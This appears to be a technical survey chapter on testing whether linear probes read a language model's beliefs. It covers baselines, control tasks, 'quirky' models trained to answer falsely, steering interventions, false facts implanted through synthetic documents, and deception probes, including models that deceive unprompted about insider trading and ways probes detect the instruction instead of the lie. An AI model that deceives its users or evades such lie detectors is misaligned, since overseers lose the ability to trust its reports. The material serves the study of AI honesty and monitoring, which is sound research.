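Labels and rules of logic don't rule out several features that a probe might read instead of belief, but experiments can rule out some of these. The easiest experiments need only data the researchers already have, while the hardest require training a model to hold a belief they have chosen. All of these tests are better at showing that a probe doesn't read belief than at confirming that it does.

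### Baselines

A fitted probe should at least beat random directions. Since random directions do well on many contrast pairs, a probe with 80% accuracy may have learned very little. A researcher can draw many random directions, choose each one's sign on the fitting data, and count how many match the fitted probe's accuracy on new data. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, did this with ten million directions and found that reasonably good ones were fairly common. If one random direction in twenty does as well as the probe, the fitting has added little. Even if none does, the probe could be reading any feature that correlates with truth in those data.

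Shuffled labels test the fitting procedure. The researcher assigns "true" and "false" at random, fits a probe to these labels, and scores it on held-out statements whose labels are also random. The average accuracy over many shuffles should be about 50%. If it is higher, information about the test labels is leaking into the procedure, for example because the researcher chose the best layer on the test set.

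A third baseline is a classifier that sees only the text, such as one that scores a statement by adding up a weight for each word. In the grid of statements about Paris, the true ones are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain", and the false ones are "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in Spain". Together, the two true statements contain exactly the same words as the two false ones, so the two pairs have equal total scores, and the classifier cannot rank both true statements above both false ones. A probe that can do this must be using more than the separate words.

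Many existing datasets are less carefully balanced. SNLI, for example, contains descriptions of pictures, and Schouten and colleagues point out that a classifier can predict the labels from the descriptions alone, because their wording differs with the label. If the wording didn't differ, a language model that can't see the pictures should only be able to guess which descriptions are accurate. When a text-only classifier does as well as a probe, we can't tell from the data whether the probe uses anything more than the wording. Finding out requires data in which the wording doesn't predict the label.

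Marks and Tegmark built a similar baseline for likelihood. They collected text that makes no factual claim and ended each passage with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token, according to LLaMA-13B's probabilities. Probes fitted to tell these endings apart did well on Spanish translations, where the correlation between truth and log probability is 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones, such as negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89. Probes fitted on true and false statements did much better overall, so they must use something besides likelihood.

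### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the internal representations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

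Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on real parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them, since the network did almost as well on random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real parts of speech only to 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

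Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

For a truth probe, a researcher could toss a coin for each city and label every statement about it "true" or "false" accordingly, whatever the statement says. The test statements must then concern the same cities as the fitting data, paired with different countries. If no city appeared in both sets, no probe could learn the control task, and every probe would look selective. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

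| Probe | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Neural network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The linear probe is the better choice here because it is more selective, despite its lower accuracy. But high selectivity shows only that the probe relies on a pattern in the activations. A linear probe that detected likely text could be just as selective as one that detected truth.

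### Models whose output and knowledge come apart

On ordinary facts, a model usually says what it represents as true, so a probe could do well by predicting the model's output rather than reading its belief. To distinguish the output from the belief, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. As in EleutherAI's test of VINC-S, each model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts "27 + 15 = 52" and rejects "27 + 15 = 42".

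The probes were fitted on prompts with Alice and then applied to prompts with Bob. The right answer and the model's answer nearly always agree on Alice's prompts, so the fitting data can't determine which of them a probe will track. On Bob's prompts, a probe that tracks the right answer will still rank statements correctly, while one that tracks the model's answer will repeat Bob's mistakes.

The result is the share of a gap in AUROC that the probe recovers:

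share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All the AUROCs here measure how well a probe ranks statements by the correct answer. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice's prompts. A share of 0% means that a probe does no better than the floor, and 100% means that it matches the ceiling.

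In a harder version, Mallen and colleagues fitted the probes only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. This test is closer to the situation that motivates the research, in which people can check only the easier answers. For arithmetic, they measured difficulty by the size of the numbers. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

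| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means on single prompts | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | 66% | 54% |

A probe can recover the right answer from the activations even when the model doesn't need it to produce Bob's wrong one. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it is east of Greenwich. The best method recovered 91% of the gap on that dataset and 92% on addition, where the model may have to work out the right sum to produce Bob's wrong one. Needing the right answer as an intermediate step therefore can't explain much of the result.

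Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts is at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.95, for example, the threshold is 0.9275. The rule requires no data from Bob, which matters because a researcher who suspects a model of giving false answers may not know when it does so.

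CCS and CRC-TPC rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their results on Alice's prompts predicted their results on Bob's fairly well. But training on unlabelled questions did not help them. When Mallen and colleagues fitted them on every question, including the hard ones with Bob, the share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for CRC-TPC. CCS also did worse when the prompts varied in style. On Mistral-7B, using many templates instead of one reduced its share from 67% to slightly below zero. Ending all of the varied prompts with the same question about whether the statement was correct brought it back to 52%.

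The results are good evidence that a probe can do more than predict the model's next answer, but weaker evidence that it reads the model's own belief. Mallen and colleagues also fitted probes to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, then applied them to Alice's prompts. These probes did not follow the model's output either. The model therefore seems to represent what Bob would say even when answering as Alice, and a probe fitted on Alice's prompts could be reading what Alice would say. Alice is always right in these data, so the experiment can't distinguish her opinion from the truth.

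The fine-tuned models are also easier to study than the ones people worry about, because they answer truthfully on a known set of prompts, where researchers can fit a probe. A model might instead use the same process for every question, and that process might depart from the truth only where nobody can check. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover this case. Cooney found that probes did much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, which is another reason for caution.

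Even when a probe's answer is doubtful, its scores may help researchers detect that the model isn't processing a question in its usual way. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe scores from all layers for Alice's easy questions and measured how far the scores for a new question lay from the usual pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, but it can't be used to determine which answer is right.

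### Intervening along the direction

None of the tests so far shows that the model uses the direction. To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two Spanish vocabulary statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third statement to label. They then added the probe's direction to the activations around the end of the third statement, scaled so that the probe would score a shifted average false statement the same as an average true one. If the model relies on this direction, adding it should make the model start to label false statements TRUE, and subtracting it should make the model start to label true statements FALSE.

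They measured the result by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. Let *d* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the normalised effect is

(*d* for false statements after the change − *d* for false statements before) / (*d* for true statements − *d* for false statements before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and that adding the direction raises the false-statement average to 0.5. The effect is (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.79. An effect of zero means the model's labels didn't change, and an effect of one means it labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

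Marks and Tegmark fitted their directions on other topics, such as cities and countries, so an effect on Spanish vocabulary can't come from something specific to those topics. The first two columns of results below are for the 13-billion-parameter model, and the last two are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
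|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmed and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, affirmed and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, affirmed and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

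The truth probes in the table classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy, but their directions had very different effects, especially in the smaller model. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses a direction. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements even improved accuracy on Spanish while reducing the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

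Passing this test does not establish that a direction represents truth. In the fourth row, a direction fitted on likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model, although probes fitted on that text were poor at detecting truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated in the Spanish translations. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would separate the two. The test also measures only how the model labels the altered statement. If the direction carried a belief that "carne" means "meat", changing it should also affect how the model translates a menu.

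Mallen and colleagues intervened on their quirky models by reflecting each activation across the average along the probe's direction. Difference of means again had a much larger effect than logistic regression. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where difference of means had transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the later layers may handle an altered activation badly, with errors building up from layer to layer, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction.

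### Why accurate probes can have no effect

A probe can also fail the intervention test because of how it was fitted. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this for regression probes, which predict a number such as a person's year of birth. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other. The weight that the probe gives to a component is then

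*w* = *c* / (*v* + λ/*n*)

where *c* is the component's covariance with the target, *v* is its variance, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, the weight is just *c*/*v*. A component that hardly varies can therefore get an enormous weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny.

The next table uses invented numbers for 100 examples and a target with a variance of one:

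| Component | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Irrelevant | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Chance alone would typically give the second component a covariance of about this size. Without a penalty, the probe points almost entirely along this irrelevant component. The penalty nearly removes the probe's weight on it and barely changes the weight on the other component.

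Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They took the activations for two people, replaced the first person's component along the probe's direction with the second person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. With the unpenalised probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically to change the output reduced it to 6.4. The penalised probe's direction was within 26° of that trained direction, even though the probe was fitted using only the years of birth, while the unpenalised probe's direction was 85° away.

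The unpenalised probe's predictions became much worse on new people, so testing on them would have revealed a problem. But testing on new data doesn't always reveal one. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one, but changing activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had virtually no effect on the output.

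The study covers one large model and no truth probes, most of which use logistic regression or difference of means, but it offers a possible explanation for Marks and Tegmark's results. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. When the target is either true or false, those covariances point in the same direction as the difference of means, so difference of means doesn't inflate quiet components as unpenalised regression does. Difference of means isn't necessarily the best choice, since too strong a penalty also weakened the effect in Llama-2-7B. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one whose direction changes the output most faithfully.

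### Coherence when the context changes

A belief should respond to evidence and ignore noise. Schouten and colleagues tested this by placing a premise before a statement, called the hypothesis, and describing the premise in the prompt as correct or incorrect. In one example, the premise is "December is during the winter for New York" and the hypothesis is that New York's days are shortest in December.

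Whether a premise in the prompt should change the probe's score depends on the kind of belief the probe reads. A prior belief is what the model would think without the premise, so the score should stay the same. A conditional belief accepts what the prompt says about the premise, so the score should rise when the prompt calls the premise correct but not when it calls the premise incorrect. A model might also judge the premise for itself and let that judgment affect the hypothesis, which Schouten and colleagues call a marginal belief. The score should then be the same whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect. They treat conditional and marginal beliefs as equally legitimate ways to use the context.

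They express each error as a multiple of the premise effect, the change that a relevant premise causes when the prompt calls it correct. Here is an example with invented scores:

| What comes before the hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| A supporting premise, called correct | 0.80 |
| The same premise, called incorrect | 0.60 |
| Random letters, called correct | 0.65 |

The premise effect is 0.30. The random letters change the score by 0.15, so their error is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. Calling the premise incorrect raises the score by 0.10, an error of 0.33 if the probe is meant to read a conditional belief. If it is meant to read a marginal belief, the error is 0.67, because the scores for the two versions of the premise differ by 0.20. The error for the random letters should be zero in either case, because they carry no information about daylight in New York.

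The results for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank, a set of school-level science questions, were much worse. The table shows the layer where each probe had the lowest errors overall. The last row is for the model's own choice between the words "correct" and "incorrect".

| Method | Premises in the fitting data | Accuracy with a relevant premise | Error from random letters | Error from an unrelated premise |
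|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 92% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Difference of means | No | 86% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 95% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | Yes | 89% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Model's own answer | – | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Random letters influenced the first probe almost as much as a relevant fact did, although the probe was 92% accurate. Fitting on statements with premises roughly halved the error from random letters. The larger Llama-2-13B was not consistently better. The figures for unrelated premises are harder to judge because the unrelated premises in this dataset were distractors that someone had originally considered relevant, and some may bear slightly on the question.

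No layer contained a prior belief unaffected by the context. Wherever a probe was better than chance, its score changed with the premises in the prompt, even if it was fitted without any. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, an instruction-tuned version was much more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt called the premise correct. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat statements in its prompt as true.

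On SNLI, one logistic regression probe trained without premises was 85% accurate when a relevant premise came first, but the test exposed a problem. The probe's average score for descriptions that followed from the premise was 0.67 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.75 when the prompt called it incorrect. A reasonable belief in such a description would not get stronger because the premise was called incorrect. Schouten and colleagues connect the behaviour of such probes to the shortcuts in SNLI's wording.

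They also moved the activations of a premise along the probe's direction in Llama-2-13B and measured the probe's score for the hypothesis that followed. Pushing a supporting premise towards falsity made the hypothesis less probable, by at most about ten percentage points. Pushing a contradicting premise the same way made the hypothesis more probable. Logistic regression again had less effect than difference of means. This is a stricter test of whether the model uses the direction than changing a TRUE or FALSE label, because the effect has to reach a different statement through the model's own inference. But the same direction both causes the change and measures it, so the test can't show whether the model would also act differently.

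Schouten and colleagues conclude that current probes don't justify attributing beliefs to these models. They accept that the problem could be in the probes or in the models, but because they used several methods, a flaw in any single one is a less likely explanation. Either way, the direction seems to carry information that the model uses in its reasoning, but also to be affected by irrelevant text.

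### Beliefs changed on purpose

Researchers can also give a model a new belief and check whether the probe's score changes. One way is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated articles and reports written as though a false claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared it with putting the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

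The researchers first looked for signs of belief in the model's behaviour. A model that believed the claim should assume, when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, that the ovens run hotter and wear out sooner. Models that were given the claim in a prompt or trained on documents containing it tended to reason this way, while directly edited models mostly didn't. But the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it or when the researchers asked them to criticise a text that contained it, whereas the models trained on documents mostly kept it.

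Ordinary truth probes did not detect this difference. Slocum and colleagues fitted them on basic facts unrelated to the implanted ones, and the probes tended to classify the false claims as true in both the prompted and the trained models. The probes may read something shallower than belief, such as what the context presents as true. Or the prompt may have changed the model's belief, but only until someone challenged it. Scoring the claim again after the challenge would help distinguish these explanations, because under the second, the probe's score should fall along with the model's confidence.

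Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder with adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the same model, fitted probes to tell true from false on some of these facts, and tested them on others. The model had learned all 40 from generated documents, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting that kind of training. The probes identified most of the held-out false facts. The exceptions were several invented events dated close to the end of the model's original training data, which were among the most plausible claims.

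The model may still have represented most of the implanted claims as false, regardless of its answers. However, the adversarial probes could also have detected a conflict with other things the model had learned. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts much of physics, whereas a false event just before the cutoff contradicts very little. Even if the model had accepted the gravity claim, its activations might reflect that conflict. Passing the adversarial test is therefore good evidence that an implanted belief resembles an ordinary one, but failing it doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim.

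Implanting one belief can also change others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that training a finished chat model on synthetic documents made it more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. They call this reality drift. In one experiment, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before it was trained on documents about an invented AI company, and a 55% chance afterward.

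To reduce the drift, they trained the base model, the version that exists before any chat training, and added the resulting change in its weights to the chat model. They call this grafting. The grafted model accepted the invented company at least as readily, but it gave Harry Potter only a 25% chance of being real. Nutter and colleagues measured these beliefs by asking whether things were real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. They also fitted truth probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements that something exists. The table shows how much higher real things scored than made-up ones in Qwen3-14B, averaged over four experiments:

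| Model | Gap from the model's answers | Gap from the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87 points | 30 points |
| Documents added to the chat model | 31 points | 10 points |
| Grafted | 70 points | 19 points |

Grafting does less damage than direct training by both measures, but the kind of damage differs. In the model's answers, training mostly made invented things seem real, whereas in the probe scores it mostly made real things seem less real. The probe score for real things fell from 76% to 60% in the directly trained model and to 67% in the grafted one, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50% and 48%, respectively. Even before training, the probes rated made-up things almost as likely to be real as not, so interpreting these scores as degrees of belief would be risky.

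Drift also makes it harder to use implanted beliefs to test a probe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training raises the score of the implanted claim from 0.2 to 0.9, and the score of unrelated false claims from 0.2 to 0.6. More than half of the rise is then not specific to the implanted belief, and a test that measured only the implanted claim would make the probe look better than it is. A simple check is to also score false claims that the training documents never mention.

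These studies used different probes and models, and no method was best in all of them. Logistic regression on pairs recovered the most truth from quirky models, but logistic regression was usually worse than difference of means at changing a model's behavior. If one probe meets the accuracy standard in one study and a different probe meets the use standard in another, those results don't show that either probe reads belief. This is a good reason to test all four belief criteria together, as Mendozza and Søgaard did.

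### When the probe and the output disagree

When a probe gives a high score to a statement the model calls false, the model may be lying, but there are several more ordinary explanations.

A probe and a model's output can disagree because the model is unsure. Suppose that on 200 of 1,000 questions, the model's evidence is evenly balanced. If small differences in wording independently determine the model's answer and the probe's on those 200, the two will disagree about 100 times, even if the model never misreports a belief. Comparing the disagreements with the confidence of the model and the probe would show whether this is happening.

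The model may also favour one answer word over another. Burns and colleagues corrected for this in zero-shot answers, and a similar correction improved accuracy by a few percentage points in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Without this correction, some apparent disagreements between the probe and the model's answers arise only because the model says "true" or "false" too often.

Measured belief also depends on how researchers read the model's output. Nutter and colleagues compared the probabilities of two possible answers, such as "real" and "fictional". For four of their seven question wordings, Qwen3-14B typically had less than a 5% chance of writing either answer next. They therefore also let the models write freely and had another model classify the replies. The two methods gave closely matching rankings of groups and models, but the scores themselves could differ widely. In the directly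 trained version of Qwen3-14B, belief in well-known fictional things was 53% by the first method and 30% by the second.

A probe can also extract information that the model fails to use. In Schouten and colleagues' experiments, most of the probes were more accurate than the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect". The probes had an advantage because they were fitted to that exact task, while the model had to rely on whatever link between its activations and those words it had learned in training. Sometimes the model's output is right and the probe is wrong, which may easily happen when the probe can't handle negation.

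Finally, a model can say something it represents as false without trying to deceive anyone. If a user asks for a wrong answer about where Paris is and the model says Egypt, it is following instructions, and Marks and Tegmark exclude such cases from their definition of truth for this reason. Similarly, changing the name in a quirky model's prompt from Alice to Bob changes its answer, while a good probe's score still tracks the truth. This disagreement between answer and probe is about as clear as researchers can produce, but the model gives Bob's answers because it was trained to imitate them. Calling them lies would require evidence that the model gives false answers to make someone believe them, which a truth probe doesn't measure.

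## Building the same kind of probe for a different property

Researchers who want to detect deception need a different probe, because a truth probe doesn't measure whether a model is trying to deceive anyone. They usually keep the original design but write new contrastive pairs. Other researchers have done the same for harmfulness, text quality, whether the model is being tested, and what a character in a story believes.

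### Why the design can be reused

The CCS loss doesn't refer to truth, so it can be used for any property that exactly one member of each pair has, such as politeness. Farquhar and colleagues used this as an objection to CCS, but it also makes the design reusable. Since the loss doesn't specify a property, the pairs have to be chosen to single out the intended one.

Researchers can write the new pairs in two ways. A question pair keeps the text fixed and changes the answer to a question about it. For politeness, a researcher could take "Send me the report", add "Is this request polite?", and end one copy with "Yes" and the other with "No". A text pair changes the text itself, for example by pairing "Could you send me the report, please?" with "Send me the report".

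With question pairs, the right answer is "Yes" for some requests and "No" for others, so centring works as it does for truth. But the probe still picks out the right answer, so it probably detects whether the claim "this request is polite" is true, rather than politeness itself.

Text pairs put every polite request on the same side, so centring each side would remove the difference in politeness. Researchers therefore usually take the difference of means, which also picks up the word "please" and the extra length. Success with text pairs also implies less about the model than success with question pairs, because the activations only have to reflect the wording. For question pairs, they must contain some information about whether an answer fits.

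### Harmfulness

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" (harmful) and "Women are effective leaders in many fields" (safe). In other pairs, the two statements differ only by the word "not". The researchers added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which gave four inputs per pair, and fitted an ordinary linear CCS probe to the centred activations.

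The new part is a check on whether the four scores fit together. Here are the scores that a good probe might give to a negation pair:

| Statement | With "Yes" | With "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Women are not too emotional to lead (safe) | *a* = 0.92 | *b* = 0.08 |
| Women are too emotional to lead (harmful) | *c* = 0.11 | *d* = 0.89 |

Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so *a* should be close to *d*, and *b* close to *c*. The first metric, Polar Consistency, measures departures from this:

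½[(*a* − *d*)² + (*b* − *c*)²] × sign(*a* − *c*) × sign(*d* − *b*)

In the example, both differences are 0.03 in size, so the first factor is 0.0009. Both signs are positive because the probe scores the safe statement higher whichever answer word follows, so the result is also 0.0009. Despite the metric's name, the best result is a small positive number.

The second metric, the Contradiction Index, is *ac* + *bd*. If we treat the scores as independent probabilities, it is the chance that the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Here it is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or 0.17. With scores of 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46, the probe would accept both statements when "Yes" follows them. Its Polar Consistency would be −0.21 and its Contradiction Index 0.74.

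The metrics have to be used together. A probe that gave every input 0.5 would have a Polar Consistency of zero, which looks excellent, and only its Contradiction Index of 0.5 would show that something was wrong. Even together, the metrics don't show which statement the probe favours, which is the familiar sign problem. Scores of 0.14, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.09 favour the harmful statement throughout, yet they give a Polar Consistency of 0.003 and a Contradiction Index of 0.20, nearly as good as the results in the example.

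Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. The probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of models with at least two billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. For the larger models, the median Contradiction Index at that level of accuracy was 0.41, which is closer to the 0.5 of an uninformative probe than to the 0.17 in the example. The index may be high because the scores are far from 0 and 1, rather than because they contradict each other, since a perfectly coherent probe that only gave scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an index of 0.42.

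A control shows that the probes respond to the meaning of "not". When the researchers replaced the word with the meaningless string "ttt", the two metrics changed by an average of 0.27 and 0.32 in the larger models. The metrics differed much less, by 0.03 and 0.07, between a dataset made only with negation and one that also included rewordings. The researchers had also spread "not" almost evenly across the negation dataset (53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones), so a probe could learn very little by merely detecting the word.

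But the control can't distinguish harmfulness from truth, because the safe statements are mostly ones that a well-informed person would accept and the harmful ones are mostly false. An ordinary truth probe could get the same results. Separating the two would require false but harmless statements, such as "Paris is in Spain", and true but harmful ones, such as one that reveals a private person's home address. Without them, the probe is best understood as a truth probe for sensitive topics.

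### Text quality

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps nearly all of the original design. The prompt shows the model two texts, labelled Choice 1 and Choice 2, and asks which is better on a quality such as coherence. Each contrast pair has two versions of this prompt, one giving Choice 1 as the answer and the other giving Choice 2. The researchers take the activations at the final token, centre each side and subtract one from the other. Their probe is either the top principal component of these differences, as in CRC-TPC, or a logistic regression trained on them with labels.

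Coherence has no clear line between yes and no, and people usually rate it on a scale, such as 1 to 5. Comparing two texts solves this problem because one of them usually has the higher rating. The members of a pair differ by a single token, and the better text can come first or second. If a model tends to favour the first text, that tendency adds roughly the same amount to every difference, and centring removes it.

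Maiya and colleagues tested models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on three datasets about text quality and three about common-sense reasoning. For every model except the smallest, the unsupervised probes agreed with people's judgements better than the model's own answers did. The researchers ran each prompt in both orders to correct for position, which made the comparison fair. A probe on a small model almost always did better than prompting a much larger one from the same family.

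Logistic regression with 5,000 labelled examples did better still, and on Gemma 2 models it beat fine-tuning with the same number of examples. Labels helped more with text quality than with common sense. The researchers suggest that this is because quality is more subjective, so labels let the probe align with the raters. This helps with predicting ratings, but the labelled probe may only have learned the raters' taste. The unsupervised probe can't do that, because ratings can at most set its sign. Its success is therefore better evidence that the model represents one text as better than the other.

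### Rankings and uncertain answers

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* that ranking many items in a single order also provides logical constraints that a probe can use without labels. In their simplest version, they ask whether one item ranks above another, end the prompt with "Yes" or "No", and leave CCS unchanged. A list of eight countries gives 28 comparisons, or 56 if we count both orders. Burns and colleagues sometimes did well with even fewer pairs, so one list may be enough to fit a probe.

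Running a model on every comparison takes a lot of compute as lists grow, so Stoehr and colleagues also tried one prompt per item. For countries, each prompt is "The size of Canada is", or the same phrase with another country's name, followed by a blank. The probe scores the activation at the blank, and the loss then compares the scores of different countries.

The CCS loss doesn't suit such scores. It would require the scores of any two countries to add up to one, with one of them near zero. Canada is smaller than Russia and slightly larger than China, so it would need a low score next to Russia and a high one next to China, but it has only one score. One of the alternatives requires only a gap of at least *m* between any two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

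min{max(0, *s*₁ − *s*₂ + *m*), max(0, *s*₂ − *s*₁ + *m*)}

Suppose *m* is 0.2 and Russia, Canada and China score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Every pair of scores differs by more than *m*, so the loss is zero. The CCS consistency loss for Russia and Canada alone would be (0.9 + 0.6 − 1)², or 0.25.

However, the new loss is zero for any order with wide enough gaps, so it would also be zero if Canada scored 0.9, China 0.6 and Russia 0.3. With eight items and activations that have hundreds of coordinates, some linear probe can produce almost any order. Like CCS, the method can therefore only work if the intended ranking is prominent in the activations. Naming the criterion in every prompt presumably helps.

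Stoehr and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets, including countries ranked by size, adjectives by intensity and product reviews by how favourable they were. The probes beat prompting on two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and did at least as well on the larger MPT-7B. The version that performed best on average used a loss that compares the distances among three items at a time. Another version fits a single direction with a threshold for each rank and encourages the probe to use every rank once. All three models are weak by current standards, so the advantage over prompting may not hold for newer ones.

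Some statements have no clear answer, at least for the model. *Does It Know?* extends CCS with a third class, so that a probe trained without labels can classify a statement as true, false or uncertain. Setting aside the uncertain statements made the probe more accurate on the rest, across a range of models and tasks. Checking the third class requires statements the model should be uncertain about, so the paper introduces a set of true and falsified facts from dated news articles, some of which describe events after a given model's training cutoff. The model can't have learned about those events, although it might still make a confident guess.

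### Deception

Most deception probes are built from text pairs, because instructing a model to lie is an easy way to get labels. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the activations of models they had instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceives without being told to, for example about insider trading.

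Like the original, a probe for a different property is linear and built from a contrast between two conditions. But it needs labels, which the original did not, and the activations usually come from a whole response instead of a single answer word.

The main risk is again that a probe detects only the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out that in the training data of several earlier probes, the system prompt alone predicts the label, and in some of these datasets it is the only difference between honest and deceptive examples. Testing on uninstructed deception, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, helps guard against this because there is no instruction to detect.

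The same paper tests three other things that a probe might detect instead of truth. In each test, the feature goes with false answers rather than true ones:

| Feature | How the test reverses its usual link with truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The prompt gives examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so another wrong answer becomes the likelier continuation |
| A persona's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so |
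| Compliance | The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)", which is correct, and "[11]", which follows the instruction |

All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests, while the paper's own probe passed all three. It is also linear, but its training data combine elementary facts with answers that conflict with an instruction. This supports the view that the choice of pairs matters more than the choice of classifier, although the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests.

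Deception is also harder to label than truth, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. To establish what a model believes, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* samples five answers to each question under an ordinary assistant prompt and discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. It then counts any later answer that contradicts the assistant's answer as a lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther who would sincerely give that answer. The paper defends this definition on safety grounds, arguing that users see the same false content whatever the reason.

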